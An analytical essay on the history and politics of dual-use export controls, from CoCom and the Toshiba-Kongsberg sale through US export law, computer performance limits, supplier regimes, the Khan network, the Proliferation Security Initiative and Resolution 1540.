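Civilian and military industry use much of the same technology. After a 1976 Pentagon task force recommended controlling know-how, officials began a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered about fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networks, and eventually filled 800 pages. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, an interview in Texas National Security Review, Mastanduno explains how such controls expand. If the Soviet Union could not buy a supercomputer, it might link many personal computers to get close to the same power. Officials were therefore tempted to restrict personal computers as well, but the allies replied that shops everywhere sold them.

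Crises also create pressure to punish the adversary by whatever means are available. Western companies had equipped a Soviet truck factory on the Kama River, and American officials had considered the trade harmless. But in 1979 Soviet troops drove trucks made at the factory into Afghanistan, and politicians demanded to know why the United States had allowed the exports. The United States then urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, even common commercial models.

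Politicians also compete to look tough. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised every case in which Western trade seemed to have helped the Soviet military. An official who blocked a harmless export would annoy one company, but one who approved a harmful export might have to explain it at a congressional hearing. Lind and Mastanduno say this made officials take a "better safe than sorry" approach.

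These pressures explain American policy better than they explain CoCom's list. The shared list shrank sharply in 1954 and had only 149 embargoed items in 1976. By the late 1980s, according to Wrubel, the main American dual-use list had 214 categories, but only 124 matched CoCom's. The number of entries is a crude measure, since officials can widen an entry by changing its technical threshold. But other evidence also suggests that the allies limited the list's growth. When Washington tried to extend controls from products to know-how, several governments replied that they had no legal authority to restrict it.

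Because CoCom required unanimity, any member could block American attempts to add to the narrow list. This left Washington with two bad choices when it wanted broader controls. It could act alone and hurt American exporters, or try to impose its rules on foreign companies, as it did in the pipeline dispute.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved equipment with an obvious military use. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American navy man, that the United States could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for machines that could make quieter propellers.

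A small Japanese trading firm put the Soviet buyer in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, which agreed to sell four milling machines. Each could control movement along nine axes, which let it cut the complex curves of an advanced propeller. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines. To get export licences, the companies claimed that the machines could control only two axes and were for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese inspectors did not question this, and at least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard.

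Accounts differ on how officials learned of the sale. Japanese officials said an employee of the trading firm had demanded money in December 1985 for his silence and had written to CoCom when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. An American newspaper made the sale public in April 1987.

The sale was worth about $17 million, but one Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, doubts the higher figure, which he says rested mainly on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The Soviet Union had also made some submarine advances on its own, so nobody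 can say how much of the improvement came from these machines.

Neither Japan nor Norway defended these sales. Both had accepted the rule that their companies broke, and its military purpose was clear. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, by contrast, European governments had encouraged their companies to defy Washington. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information and proposed a stricter export law. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened prison terms for violations and offered to double its licensing staff. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the United States imposed sanctions of its own.

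American motives were mixed. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that earlier diversions of computers and chip-making equipment had also helped Soviet weapons programmes without provoking such a strong response. They attribute the severity partly to American worries about competition from Japan and partly to how open the deception was.

The case also shows how a narrow rule can fail. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. France later defended those sales, saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that détente had been in fashion. Enforcement was also weak. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the American licensing office had 488.

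### How CoCom lasted 45 years

CoCom survived disputes over the pipe embargo, the pipeline sanctions and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair. Its informality helped, because a government that disagreed could look for an exception or keep quiet instead of leaving. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably have collapsed, since members such as France would not have acknowledged it publicly. The economic stakes were also modest, as trade with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom countries' trade.

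CoCom's record gives some support to the idea that a narrow aim also mattered. Member governments quarrelled for decades over the industrial list but hardly at all over the munitions and atomic energy lists. A weak target cannot explain that agreement, because the lists were aimed at the same powerful adversary. Low cost still might, because Western arms makers had little prospect of selling tanks or missiles to Moscow anyway.

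Some scholars think the embargo also achieved its purpose. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that it had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging a policy he had helped carry out, so Hanson's cautious view deserves more weight. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom worked, despite frequent evasion.

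The evasion was extensive. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world were trying to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

Soviet industry often wasted the technology it obtained. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Such failures make it hard to tell how much of the technology gap was due to CoCom. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders disliked the embargo, but they may have minded its economic cost more than its effect on their weapons.

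CoCom closed in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its members had lost the adversary that gave them a reason to cooperate. The nuclear and missile regimes, which had never targeted a named adversary, continued.

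## Why the general export law lapsed while weapons laws lasted

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the American law behind most dual-use controls, expired in August 1994, five months after CoCom closed. It had let the president license exports of civilian technology in general, from lathes to computers. Congress passed no lasting replacement until 2018. The nuclear and missile laws, which dealt only with the spread of weapons, stayed in force throughout.

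### One law for several purposes

The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) describes two main grounds for export controls under the 1979 Act. One was national security, which covered goods that could add significantly to another country's military strength and so harm American security. Officials had to stop controlling an item on this ground if foreign suppliers sold enough of it at comparable quality. The president could keep the control anyway, but he then had to ask those suppliers' governments to restrict the item too.

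The foreign policy ground let the president restrict exports to advance American policy, meet international obligations or punish support for terrorism. These controls expired after a year unless he renewed them. A third, minor ground allowed limits on exports of scarce goods. In 2010 it still applied to western red cedar and to horses exported by sea.

The 1979 Act controlled dual-use items for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons on foreign policy grounds, which Carter also cited among his reasons for restricting grain. The Act therefore served nearly every aim an export control can have. Members of Congress had one question to decide in a bill about Iran's missile suppliers, but a bill to renew the Act reopened arguments about computers, satellites, machine tools and China.

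The Act also had an expiry date. Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues (2003), in *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*, note that Congress had traditionally granted presidents this power only for limited periods. The nuclear law of 1978 and the missile sanctions of 1990 had no expiry date, so they stayed in force unless repealed. This difference explains only part of the contrast, because Congress had renewed the Act's predecessor seven times between 1951 and 1965, largely without amendment.

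### Running the controls on emergency powers

The 1979 Act first lapsed in September 1990. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict trade after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". George H. W. Bush used it to keep the export regulations in force, naming the 1979 Act's expiry as the threat.

Congress passed two short extensions in 1993 and 1994, and Clinton declared a new emergency when the second ran out. Another extension lasted from November 2000 to August 2001. George W. Bush then returned to emergency powers, and he and his successors renewed them every year until 2018. The controls depended on emergency powers for more than 25 of the 28 years after the first lapse.

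Congress tried to write a new law. The House passed a bill in 1996, but the Senate never voted on it. In 1999 the Senate Banking Committee, which handled export controls, approved another by 20 votes to 0. According to *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson 2003), the chairmen of the Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Governmental Affairs and Intelligence committees then kept it off the Senate floor. All four were Republicans, as was the bill's sponsor, Michael Enzi of Wyoming, who accused fellow Republicans of trying to shut down high-technology exports.

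### The bill of 2001

Enzi tried again in January 2001. His new bill included tougher penalties, with criminal fines for companies of up to $5 million or ten times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. It also gave exporters new ways to free their goods from control. Anyone with an interest could ask the Commerce Department to drop an item because foreign companies sold it or because it had become a mass-market product. The president could refuse on security grounds. If the request was based on foreign sales, he generally had 18 months to persuade other suppliers to restrict the item too.

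The Senate Banking Committee's *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001) records that nine Republicans and ten Democrats on the committee voted for the bill. Richard Shelby, a Republican who also chaired the Intelligence Committee, cast the only vote against it. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had promised the administration's support in return for some changes, which she said the secretaries of state, defence and commerce favoured. The committee made the changes, and the full Senate passed the bill by 85 to 14 on 6 September 2001.

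Two House committees rewrote the Export Administration Act of 2001, and the Congressional Research Service's report *Export Administration Act of 2001* compares the versions. The International Relations Committee approved the bill in August by 26 to 7, after adding 35 amendments. One amendment created a presumption that export licenses would be denied for items on the national security list if there was a significant risk that they would contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or otherwise harm American or allied security.

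The Armed Services Committee went further in March 2002, in a 44 to 6 vote. It changed "would contribute" to "could contribute", which is a much easier test to meet. Its version would have required the Commerce Department to get the Defense Department's agreement on what to control, and would have let a single department block a licence. International Relations wanted to move satellite licences from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but Armed Services struck that out.

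The Bush administration strongly opposed both sets of amendments, and the bill never reached the House floor. The 11 September attacks, five days after the Senate vote, probably hardened opposition to the bill, but the first House committee had altered it before the attacks. Partisan conflict doesn't explain the bill's failure, because Republicans held both the White House and the House.

Members of Congress divided over whether to give priority to exports or to military risk, and their committee work largely matched their views. Exporters argued that the armed forces now bought much of their technology from commercial companies, which needed foreign sales to pay for research. Their critics answered that if the armed forces needed more military research, Congress should pay for it. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, argued that the United States should not arm countries that threatened its security.

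The bill also worried people whose main concern was the spread of weapons. It would have moved missile, chemical and biological items to the national security list, where exporters could ask for controls to be lifted on the grounds that the items were widely available. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, had warned that the same test in a similar 1999 bill would end controls on anything a rogue supplier was willing to sell. Supporters pointed to the president's power to keep such items under control. Both sides opposed selling missile parts to Iran, but they disagreed about how much ordinary trade to restrict in order to prevent a few dangerous sales.

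### Who paid

The weapons controls affected much less of that trade than the other controls did. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) reports that in 1992 companies applied for individual licences to export goods worth $23.9 billion, equal to 3.7 percent of all American exports but about 22 percent of advanced-technology exports. The government refused applications worth $812 million. Only 24 refusals, worth about $7 million, concerned items on the chemical and biological weapons lists.

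The same pattern holds within one industry, machine tools. In 1992, officials approved machine tool exports worth about $456 million. Only $1.8 million of that was for tools listed solely for nuclear reasons, and another $145 million was for tools listed on both national security and foreign policy grounds. Even if both groups were listed because of weapons, weapons concerns would account for only about a third of the total.

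The next table compares some weapons controls with two of the more disputed controls. Most of its figures measure trade that needed a licence, and companies lost only part of that trade.

| Subject of the control | Trade affected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools listed only for nuclear reasons | $1.8 million approved in 1992 | Nuclear weapons |
| Items listed for chemical and biological weapons | $320 million approved in 1992 | Chemical and biological weapons |
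| Chemical manufacturing equipment | $294 million approved in 2008 | Mainly chemical weapons |
| Computers | About $8 billion in individual licences in 1993 | Conventional forces, and partly nuclear weapons and missiles |
| Commercial satellites | US-built share of launches down from an average of 75 percent to 45 percent in 2000, by the industry's account | Missile technology |

Chemical equipment accounted for more approved licences than any other product in 2008, but little more than 1 percent of the value of dual-use technology licences. A control can create a lot of paperwork without costing an industry many sales.

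The country as a whole loses less than the exporters do, because when a company loses a foreign order, its workers and machines can eventually make something else. Fergusson and colleagues estimated that all export controls together probably cost the American economy $2 billion to $4 billion in 1995, at most a small fraction of 1 percent of national output. But a company that depends on one controlled product cannot spread its loss across the economy, so it has a strong reason to lobby. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly noted that the benefits of controls are hard to measure and shared by everyone.

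Exporters complained that one weapons rule, the catch-all control, forced them to investigate their customers on the government's behalf. But by 1994, officials had not penalised any company for failing to seek a licence the rule required. The Office of Technology Assessment found that several of the industry's most prominent complaints were about other controls, such as a ban, in force until March 1994, on selling fast telephone switching equipment to China.

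### Satellites and encryption

The satellite dispute is an exception, because Congress accepted a large commercial cost to protect missile technology. American companies often used Chinese rockets to launch their satellites. In April 1998 newspapers reported that some of these companies might have passed missile know-how to China. That October Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which treated satellites as arms.

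Satellite makers blamed the move for licensing delays and for their falling share of launches. The timing is consistent with their claim, though the figures are the industry's own and other factors may have contributed. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argues that European manufacturers replaced American parts and then advertised their satellites as free of American rules. He adds that China kept developing its rockets. Less than three years after Congress tightened the rule, the House International Relations Committee voted to return satellite licensing to Commerce.

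Encryption controls had little to do with weapons. Strong encryption can keep messages secret from American intelligence agencies and the police as well as from criminals. The Clinton administration allowed exports of the strongest products only if a third party held a spare key that could unlock the messages. The rule did not apply inside the United States, but officials hoped companies would sell the same version there rather than make two.

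By 1998 businesses and consumer groups opposed the encryption policy because of its cost and its threat to privacy. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would allow companies to export encryption of any strength, with some exceptions. Lewis says that foreign companies had been displacing American software makers until then, and that American companies later dominated the market.

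### How ordinary computers outgrew the limits

Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export any machine above a set limit. The limit was hard to choose because no particular speed makes a bomb possible. The United States had designed highly advanced nuclear weapons on machines far slower than those of the 1990s, and the Soviet Union and China had designed theirs with even less computing power. Faster computers were never essential, but they helped designers refine a weapon and test it less often.

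Officials therefore based the limit largely on what buyers could already get elsewhere. Congress's audit agency, GAO, complained in 2000 that the administration justified new limits by calling slower machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable", without defining either term. GAO also found that officials had not said which security interests each limit protected.

Until late 1993, the limit for most destinations was 12.5 MTOPS. A personal computer with Intel's 386 chip ran at about 4 MTOPS, but one with the new Pentium chip reached 67, more than five times the limit. The table shows the main limits for sales to countries such as China and Russia. The rules changed form several times, so the early rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

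| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Until late 1993 | 12.5 |
| Announced in September 1993 | 194 |
| March 1994 | 1,000 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO, counted four revisions between 1993 and February 2000, and there were at least three more by January 2002. From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold, doubling about every eleven months. The limit for civilian buyers doubled about every fifteen months.

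Congress made it harder for officials to update the limits as computers got faster. A defence law for 1998 required the president to justify any new limit to Congress and then wait 180 days, more than half the time the military limit was taking to double. By 1999 home computers such as Apple's G4 were close to the limit, and Apple made a television advertisement showing one surrounded by tanks. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

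Buyers could also link many ordinary computers to do the work of a large one, though this could be difficult. Andrew Grove, the head of Intel, said that connecting 9,000 processors had taken a large team two and a half years. Some experts concluded that the United States could still control the most powerful machines, but GAO judged in 2001 that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure for deciding which computers needed a licence.

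Officials sometimes raised the limit before market conditions required it. The administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. IT World Canada reported that GAO surveyed ten companies later that year and found only one with such a machine. Commercial pressure may have influenced the decision as much as foreign competition did.

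Exporters of computer equipment needed far fewer licences by 2003. The Commerce Department received more than 11,000 licence applications for computer equipment in 1993, or 42 percent of all its applications. In 2003 it received 14 such applications.

This case helps show whether export controls lasted because their aim was narrow or because they cost exporters little. Preventing nuclear proliferation was one reason for controlling fast computers, yet Washington relaxed the control when it hindered a large and growing industry. The United States also could not persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to put supercomputers on its list. Some critics argued that the NPT forbade helping another country's bomb programme in any way, whatever the cost to exporters, but neither American administrations nor other treaty members read it so strictly. Still, the aim was never purely nuclear, so the computer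 limits are not a perfect test.

The missile limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms have gone out of date much more slowly than computer limits because they describe what a weapon must do. The distance from a launcher to a city stays the same, and the weight of the lightest warhead a new nuclear state can build changes only gradually. There is also no consumer market for faster rockets to push civilian products past the limits. A computer limit describes a product's place in a market where next year's cheap model will be as fast as this year's expensive one. Officials can keep such a limit only by revising it constantly, and each revision gives exporters and their critics another chance to fight over it. The missile limits caused similar trouble only for large drones, after many armed forces began to want them.

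### Whether the lapse mattered

The licensing system kept working after the 1979 Act lapsed. Companies still applied for licences, and officials still refused some. Every president who faced an expired law, from either party, kept the rules in force. In that sense the general controls also lasted under both parties, although Congress could not agree on their terms.

But enforcement was weaker under the emergency law, including for weapons controls, because licences for missile, chemical and biological goods depended on the same emergency orders as licences for computers. For a deliberate illegal export worth $2 million, a court could have fined a company $10 million under the 1979 Act, or five times the value of the goods. Under emergency powers, the maximum in the 1990s was $50,000. Export enforcement agents also lost their police powers when the Act lapsed and had to become special deputy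 US marshals to get them back.

The lapse also exposed the system to lawsuits. The emergency law had no clear rule for keeping licence applications secret, and Milhollin's group sued to see some of them. The government won on appeal in 2003. American diplomats were also urging Russia, China and others to pass stronger export laws when their own had expired. William Reinsch, who ran export controls under Clinton, told the Senate in 1999 that this damaged American credibility.

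Congress fixed the worst of these problems in 2007, when it raised the maximum criminal fine under emergency powers to $1 million and the maximum prison term to 20 years. After that, the lapse made little difference to penalties. It had a larger effect on who made policy, because Congress could not agree on a general law and presidents set most of the rules, while Congress intervened in particular disputes such as those over computers and satellites.

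### The permanent law of 2018

Congress replaced the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) describes it as a bipartisan reform. The new Act repealed most of the old one but kept the sections that penalise companies for helping foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes.

China was a major reason for the change. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, lists concern about critical technologies reaching China as one of the main motives, along with the wish for permanent authority. The Congressional Research Service (2019) links the Act to a wider debate about American technological leadership. Congress passed the Act together with stricter rules on foreign investment as part of the annual defence bill, so the final vote is weak evidence of how many members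 supported the Act itself.

The 2018 Act counts against the idea that only a narrow aim can win support from both parties. It covers dual-use trade as broadly as the 1979 Act did, and worry about a powerful rival helped it pass. However, it mainly authorises controls and lets the president make most decisions about what to restrict, so members of Congress could support it without agreeing on those decisions. It also has no expiry date, so opponents would now need to pass a new law to end it.

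## How suppliers were kept in line and the rules extended to terrorists

The 2018 law gave the United States a permanent way to restrain its own exporters. But a weapons programme that an American company turns away can try a German, Russian or Chinese one, which gains a customer if its government allows the sale. The supplier regimes therefore had to give governments a reason to block sales that other countries might allow.

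### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose companies in countries A and B can each make a machine that a foreign weapons programme wants. The order is worth 10 to a country that fills it alone, or 5 to each if the buyer splits it. If the programme gets the machine from either country, both countries become less safe, which each counts as a loss of 8. The table shows A's results with these invented numbers, and B's results mirror them.

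| A's choice | If B refuses | If B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −8 |
| Sell, with no penalty | 2 | −3 |
| Sell, with a penalty of 4 | −2 | −7 |
| Sell, with a penalty of 6 | −4 | −9 |

Without a penalty, A does better by selling whether B refuses (2 instead of 0) or sells (−3 instead of −8). The same is true for B, so both sell and get −3, although each would have gotten 0 if both had refused.

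A penalty of 6 for selling solves the problem, because A then does better by refusing whatever B does. With a penalty of 4, A prefers to refuse if B refuses, but still prefers to sell if B sells, because the programme will get its machine anyway. With a moderate penalty, each government therefore needs to know what the other is doing.

The outcome also depends on how much harm the suppliers expect. If each valued the harm at 3 instead of 8, both would gain 2 when both sold, and neither would want a joint refusal. Many European governments saw sales of equipment for the Soviet pipeline roughly this way in 1982. Narrow controls help because they cover only sales that most suppliers consider harmful to themselves.

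### Denial notices and the no-undercut rule

Suppliers use denial notices to tell each other about sales they have refused. Members of the missile regime send theirs to the French foreign ministry, which first circulated them on paper and since about 2006 has shared them through a protected database, according to SIPRI (2022). But a less careful government can also learn from a notice that a customer is still looking for a seller. The regimes therefore added a no-undercut rule, under which members promise not to sell what another member has refused, at least without consulting it.

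Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Karako's brief for CSIS describes it as an agreement that once one member denies an item, all the others will too. According to the missile regime's (MTCR) website, members need only consult each other before considering the export. BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs* also describes a duty to consult, which covers the same or similar items going to the same user. A government that has consulted can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the government that refused.

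The rule covers different goods in different regimes:

| Regime | Items covered | What a member must do about a sale that another member has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Dual-use list | Consult the member that refused before approving |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Whole control list | Consult before considering the export |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | More sensitive dual-use items | Tell the other members after approving, within 60 days at most |

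The nuclear suppliers adopted their rule in 1992 with the dual-use guidelines, and their own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), ties it to dual-use goods. For reactors and other equipment made for nuclear use, members rely mainly on a shared condition that none of them should supply a buyer without full-scope safeguards. For the most dangerous equipment, the group's guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, call for restraint especially when a country has buyers that more than one member has refused to supply with dual-use goods.

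The missile suppliers have no inspections to use as a common condition, so they apply the duty to consult to everything on their list. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a much weaker rule. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) state that one member's refusal does not oblige others to refuse similar sales. A member can take the order, and must report it afterwards only if another member refused an essentially identical transaction in the previous three years. Wassenaar's members disagree more about which buyers of ordinary arms and industrial goods are dangerous.

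None of the regimes can punish a member that breaks its promises. The missile regime cannot check compliance, and its members raise doubts with each other privately. Denial notices can give a government confidence that others are also refusing to sell, but any penalty for selling has to come from outside the regimes.

### Penalties and rewards

Much of the penalty for breaking the rules came from US sanctions laws. In 1992 the United States penalised Glavkosmos, a Russian space agency, for agreeing to sell rocket engines and the technology for making them to India's space programme. Russia agreed in July 1993 to withhold the production technology and follow the missile guidelines, though India still got some finished engines. In return, Washington let Russian rockets launch a limited number of commercial satellites and brought Russia into the space station project, which gave Russia commercial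 benefits to weigh against the lost sale.

Membership of a regime was another reward. Members see intelligence about weapons programmes, learn how others catch smugglers and vote on what the lists cover. SIPRI notes that membership does not entitle a country to buy missile technology, but that suppliers consider it when deciding on licences. Membership also brings prestige, which mattered to governments that had once resented the regimes as a rich countries' club. According to SIPRI, India and Mexico were among the sceptics that later sought entry.

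Membership in a supplier group works as a reward only if existing members can withhold it. Officials noted in a British diplomatic record, NonPro Archive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), that the nuclear suppliers' new dual-use arrangement would let participants block governments they considered undesirable. Members can also use this power in unrelated disputes. Italy reportedly held up India's application to the missile regime in 2015 because India had detained two Italian marines. India joined a year later.

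### How Russia joined its former adversaries

The Soviet Union helped found the nuclear group while CoCom was restricting trade with the Soviets. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, distinguish arrangements that set allies against adversaries from those that unite suppliers against seekers, the countries or groups trying to get a dangerous technology. CoCom was the first kind, so Moscow could never have joined. But the two superpowers could still cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies.

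The missile regime named no adversary either, and it admitted Russia in 1995. Wassenaar's founders went further and stated in its purposes that it would "not be directed against any state or group of states". NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records an agreement, made before Wassenaar existed, to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets.

Washington also made its support for Russia's entry to Wassenaar conditional on Russia ending arms sales to Iran. In June 1995 Russia privately promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish existing deliveries by the end of 1999. In return, the United States promised to support Russia's membership and not to penalise it for the remaining deliveries. Russia became a founding member, missed the deadline and withdrew the promise in 2000. By then it was already a member with a veto, so Washington could no longer offer membership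 as a reward.

Macartney (2023), in *Evolving Threats, Un-evolving Solutions*, argues that this openness was a mistake. She writes that members hoped Russia would rise to their standards, but that it gained more access to Western technology for its armed forces, and she wants controls closer to CoCom's. Russia did disappoint that hope, and the lasting harm of admitting it was the veto it gained. But the regimes never obliged anyone to sell to Russia, and leaving it out would have meant that one of the largest missile and nuclear exporters had no duty to consult.

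### Why China adopted the rules from outside

China promised in 1992 to follow the missile guidelines, but the dispute over its sales continued. In August 1993 the United States again penalised it for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. Washington lifted those penalties in 1994 after China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles over the regime's range and payload limits. In 2002 China published its own missile export rules, with a control list much like the regime's.

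The United States offered China a larger reward for restraint on nuclear exports. The two countries had signed a civil nuclear agreement in 1985, but American companies could not use it until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. In 1997 China issued nuclear export rules and promised no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Clinton certified this in January 1998. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to join the missile regime the same year.

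The United States and several other members opposed China's application to join the missile regime, citing its weak export controls. China's interest then declined, according to SIPRI. It could avoid some American penalties by following the guidelines without joining, and it kept the freedom to interpret them. As a non-member, however, it had no vote on the lists and did not see the members' denial notices. Other governments could not easily tell whether a disputed Chinese sale broke the rules or reflected a different reading of them.

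China has since become a critic of the regimes. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that it has complained at the United Nations about undue restrictions on peaceful exports to developing countries, with support from several of them. Its complaint is weakened by SIPRI's finding that China itself has used export controls since 2020 to retaliate against other governments, mainly the United States.

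### The Khan network

The regimes were designed for governments that licensed known companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded them. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received plans for a nuclear weapon.

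The network spread its work across several countries. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts, and a businessman in Dubai arranged their shipment. Engineers and traders from Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied other equipment or skills. Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no general law controlling such exports. The manufacturer said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

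In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment of the Malaysian parts to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was carrying them to Libya. The ship was diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

The payoff table shows why the existing tools had failed. They worked on governments that expected to suffer if a weapons programme succeeded or that feared a penalty, but Khan's partners wanted money and could move production to wherever the law was weakest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments also worried that a similar network might supply terrorists. In December 2001, Wassenaar's members changed their founding document to add the aim of keeping arms and dual-use goods from terrorist groups.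 No member wanted to sell to these groups, and no country saw them as an ally or export market, as some did Iran or India.

### Catch-all controls

Cho (2018), in *Protectionist export controls could be bad for nonproliferation*, describes catch-all controls as applying to certain uses instead of specific goods. They close a loophole in list-based controls, which a buyer can avoid by ordering a machine just below a listed threshold. The United States introduced its version in the early 1990s, the missile regime required all members to have one in 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004.

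These controls depend on what the exporter or its government knows. An honest manufacturer that believes a false story about oil pipes does not need a licence, and officials can warn it only if they have intelligence about the buyer. BIS says the no-undercut rule does not cover refusals to license unlisted goods, so another member can fill the order without consulting anyone, although many governments consider such refusals in practice.

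### Stopping shipments at sea

A licence requirement cannot stop goods that have already left port. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles openly, and the United States let the ship continue because it found no legal ground to seize them.

George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. That September, eleven countries agreed to search suspicious ships in their ports and waters, to consider letting others board ships under their flags, and to share intelligence. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and it gives no country new powers on the high seas. The United States gained some boarding powers through separate agreements with countries that register many ships. Under its agreement with Liberia, it can board a suspected ship if Liberia does not answer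 its request within two hours.

Some American officials credited the initiative with the BBC China seizure, while others said the operation was separate. Participants keep most interceptions secret, so outsiders can hardly tell how many shipments the initiative has stopped.

The initiative had a partisan origin. John Bolton, the official most closely associated with it, was so unpopular with Democrats that they blocked a Senate vote on his nomination as ambassador to the United Nations in 2005. Yet in 2007 a Democratic-controlled Congress called for expanding the initiative, and in 2009 Barack Obama proposed making it a "durable international institution". More than a hundred countries have endorsed it, including Russia, which joined in 2004. China has stayed out, citing doubts about the initiative's legality. The aim was popular, but the initiative was also easy to endorse, since a government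 could do so without passing a law or giving up a sale.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

The regimes could only encourage countries such as Malaysia to adopt export controls. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required every country to have such controls. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for it.

The resolution requires every state to do three things:

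- It must not help non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.
- It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tries.
- It must keep account of related materials, guard them, police its borders and control exports, including goods that only pass through its ports.

The third duty affects far more than terrorists, because an export law that stops a smuggler can also stop a sale to a foreign government. Some countries objected that fifteen Council members were legislating for the whole world. The resolution let each government decide which controls were "appropriate" and "effective", which helped it win acceptance but made it harder to enforce. It did not prescribe a control list, but many countries have copied one from the regimes or the European Union.

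A Security Council committee collects reports from governments and matches those that need help with others that offer it. Fewer than ten of the UN's 193 members have never reported, but a report does not prove compliance, because a government can report that it has no relevant law. Bans on terrorists making these weapons are more common than working controls on exports, brokers and goods in transit, and many poorer countries have few officials to enforce either. The committee cannot punish a country that does not comply.

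The resolution led to new laws in places the Khan network had used. Pakistan passed an export control act in 2004, the United Arab Emirates adopted a law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. American pressure and embarrassment over the Khan affair probably contributed too. Russia and the United States agreed on little else after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but they still agreed on keeping these weapons from terrorists, and that November the Council unanimously extended the committee's mandate for ten years.

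### Deadlock since 2022

The regimes themselves have fared worse, because each needs the consent of every member to change a list, admit a country or choose a chair. Russia was already using this veto before the war, and since 2004 it has refused to admit any more EU or NATO members to the missile regime, although at least nine EU countries had applied by 2022. Turkey has blocked Cyprus from joining. The missile regime also had no chair in 2018–19 because nobody volunteered.

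After the invasion, Russia also made routine business difficult. It held the missile regime's chair at the time, and on 2 and 3 March 2022 it went on an official outreach mission to Belarus, from which Russian troops had just entered Ukraine. No other member joined the mission. In 2022 and 2023 neither the missile regime nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group could agree on a public statement after its annual meeting. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia accepted so few countries as chairs that Brazil ended up leading both groups at once.

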